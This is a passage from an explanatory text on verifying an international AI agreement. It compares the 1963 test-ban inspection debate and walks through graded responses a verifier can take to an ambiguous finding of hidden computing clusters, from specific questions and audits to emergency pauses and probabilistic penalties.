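The 1963 argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was about the same trade-off. Every visit would have given the United States more assurance and also a chance to spy. At the detection probabilities calculated earlier, 49% for three inspections and 79% for seven, three would have deterred cheating only if the gain from secret testing was at least slightly less than the loss from being caught. Seven would have deterred it even if the gain was up to 3.8 times the loss.

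The ratio of gain to loss depended on how valuable each government thought a few secret tests would be and how much the other side feared exposure. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the ban.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Between ignoring a suspicion and ending an agreement, a Verifier has several other options. Baker and colleagues arrange them roughly by severity.

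The mildest response is to ask. A permanent commission of experts from both sides can clear up misunderstandings and technical faults before they become public accusations. The line for AI emergencies that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could perhaps carry such questions, but a commission would also need staff who can examine the answers. Questions about a suspected hidden cluster are most useful when they are specific. An innocent state can only answer "no" to "Do you have a secret data center?", but inspectors can check its answer to "What is in this building?"

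If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Verifier can investigate one site, organization or group of employees more closely than it could investigate all of them. It might interview more people or check more chips. This also takes up the Prover's time, which gives the Prover a reason to keep good records. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant measure its entire stock again.

The next step is to examine more sensitive information. A confidential test may normally reveal only whether the Prover passed, but the two sides could let it reveal more. People could also read the declarations themselves, starting with the Prover's own employees, who may already know much of the content. As a last resort, the Verifier's staff would read the Prover's code, which would give up the confidentiality that may have persuaded the Prover to sign.

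In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those machines, but the economic cost would be high, and even an innocent Prover would lose income. Any hidden cluster would keep running. A pause therefore makes more sense after unexplained activity in a known data center than after a rumor about an unknown one.

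Baker and colleagues also consider penalties that are partial or that the enforcing states impose only with some probability. These would deter a Prover from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to justify full punishment. Suppose each small violation is worth 4 to the Prover and produces an ambiguous finding half the time. With a penalty of 10 per finding, a cheating Prover would lose an average of 5 per violation, more than the 4 it gained. An innocent Prover with a 5% chance of a false finding in the same period would lose 0.5 on average.

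Whether an innocent state would accept that loss depends on how often the Verifier's methods raise false alarms. At a rate of 40%, the state would lose 4, as much as the cheater gained from each violation, and would have good reason to leave the agreement.
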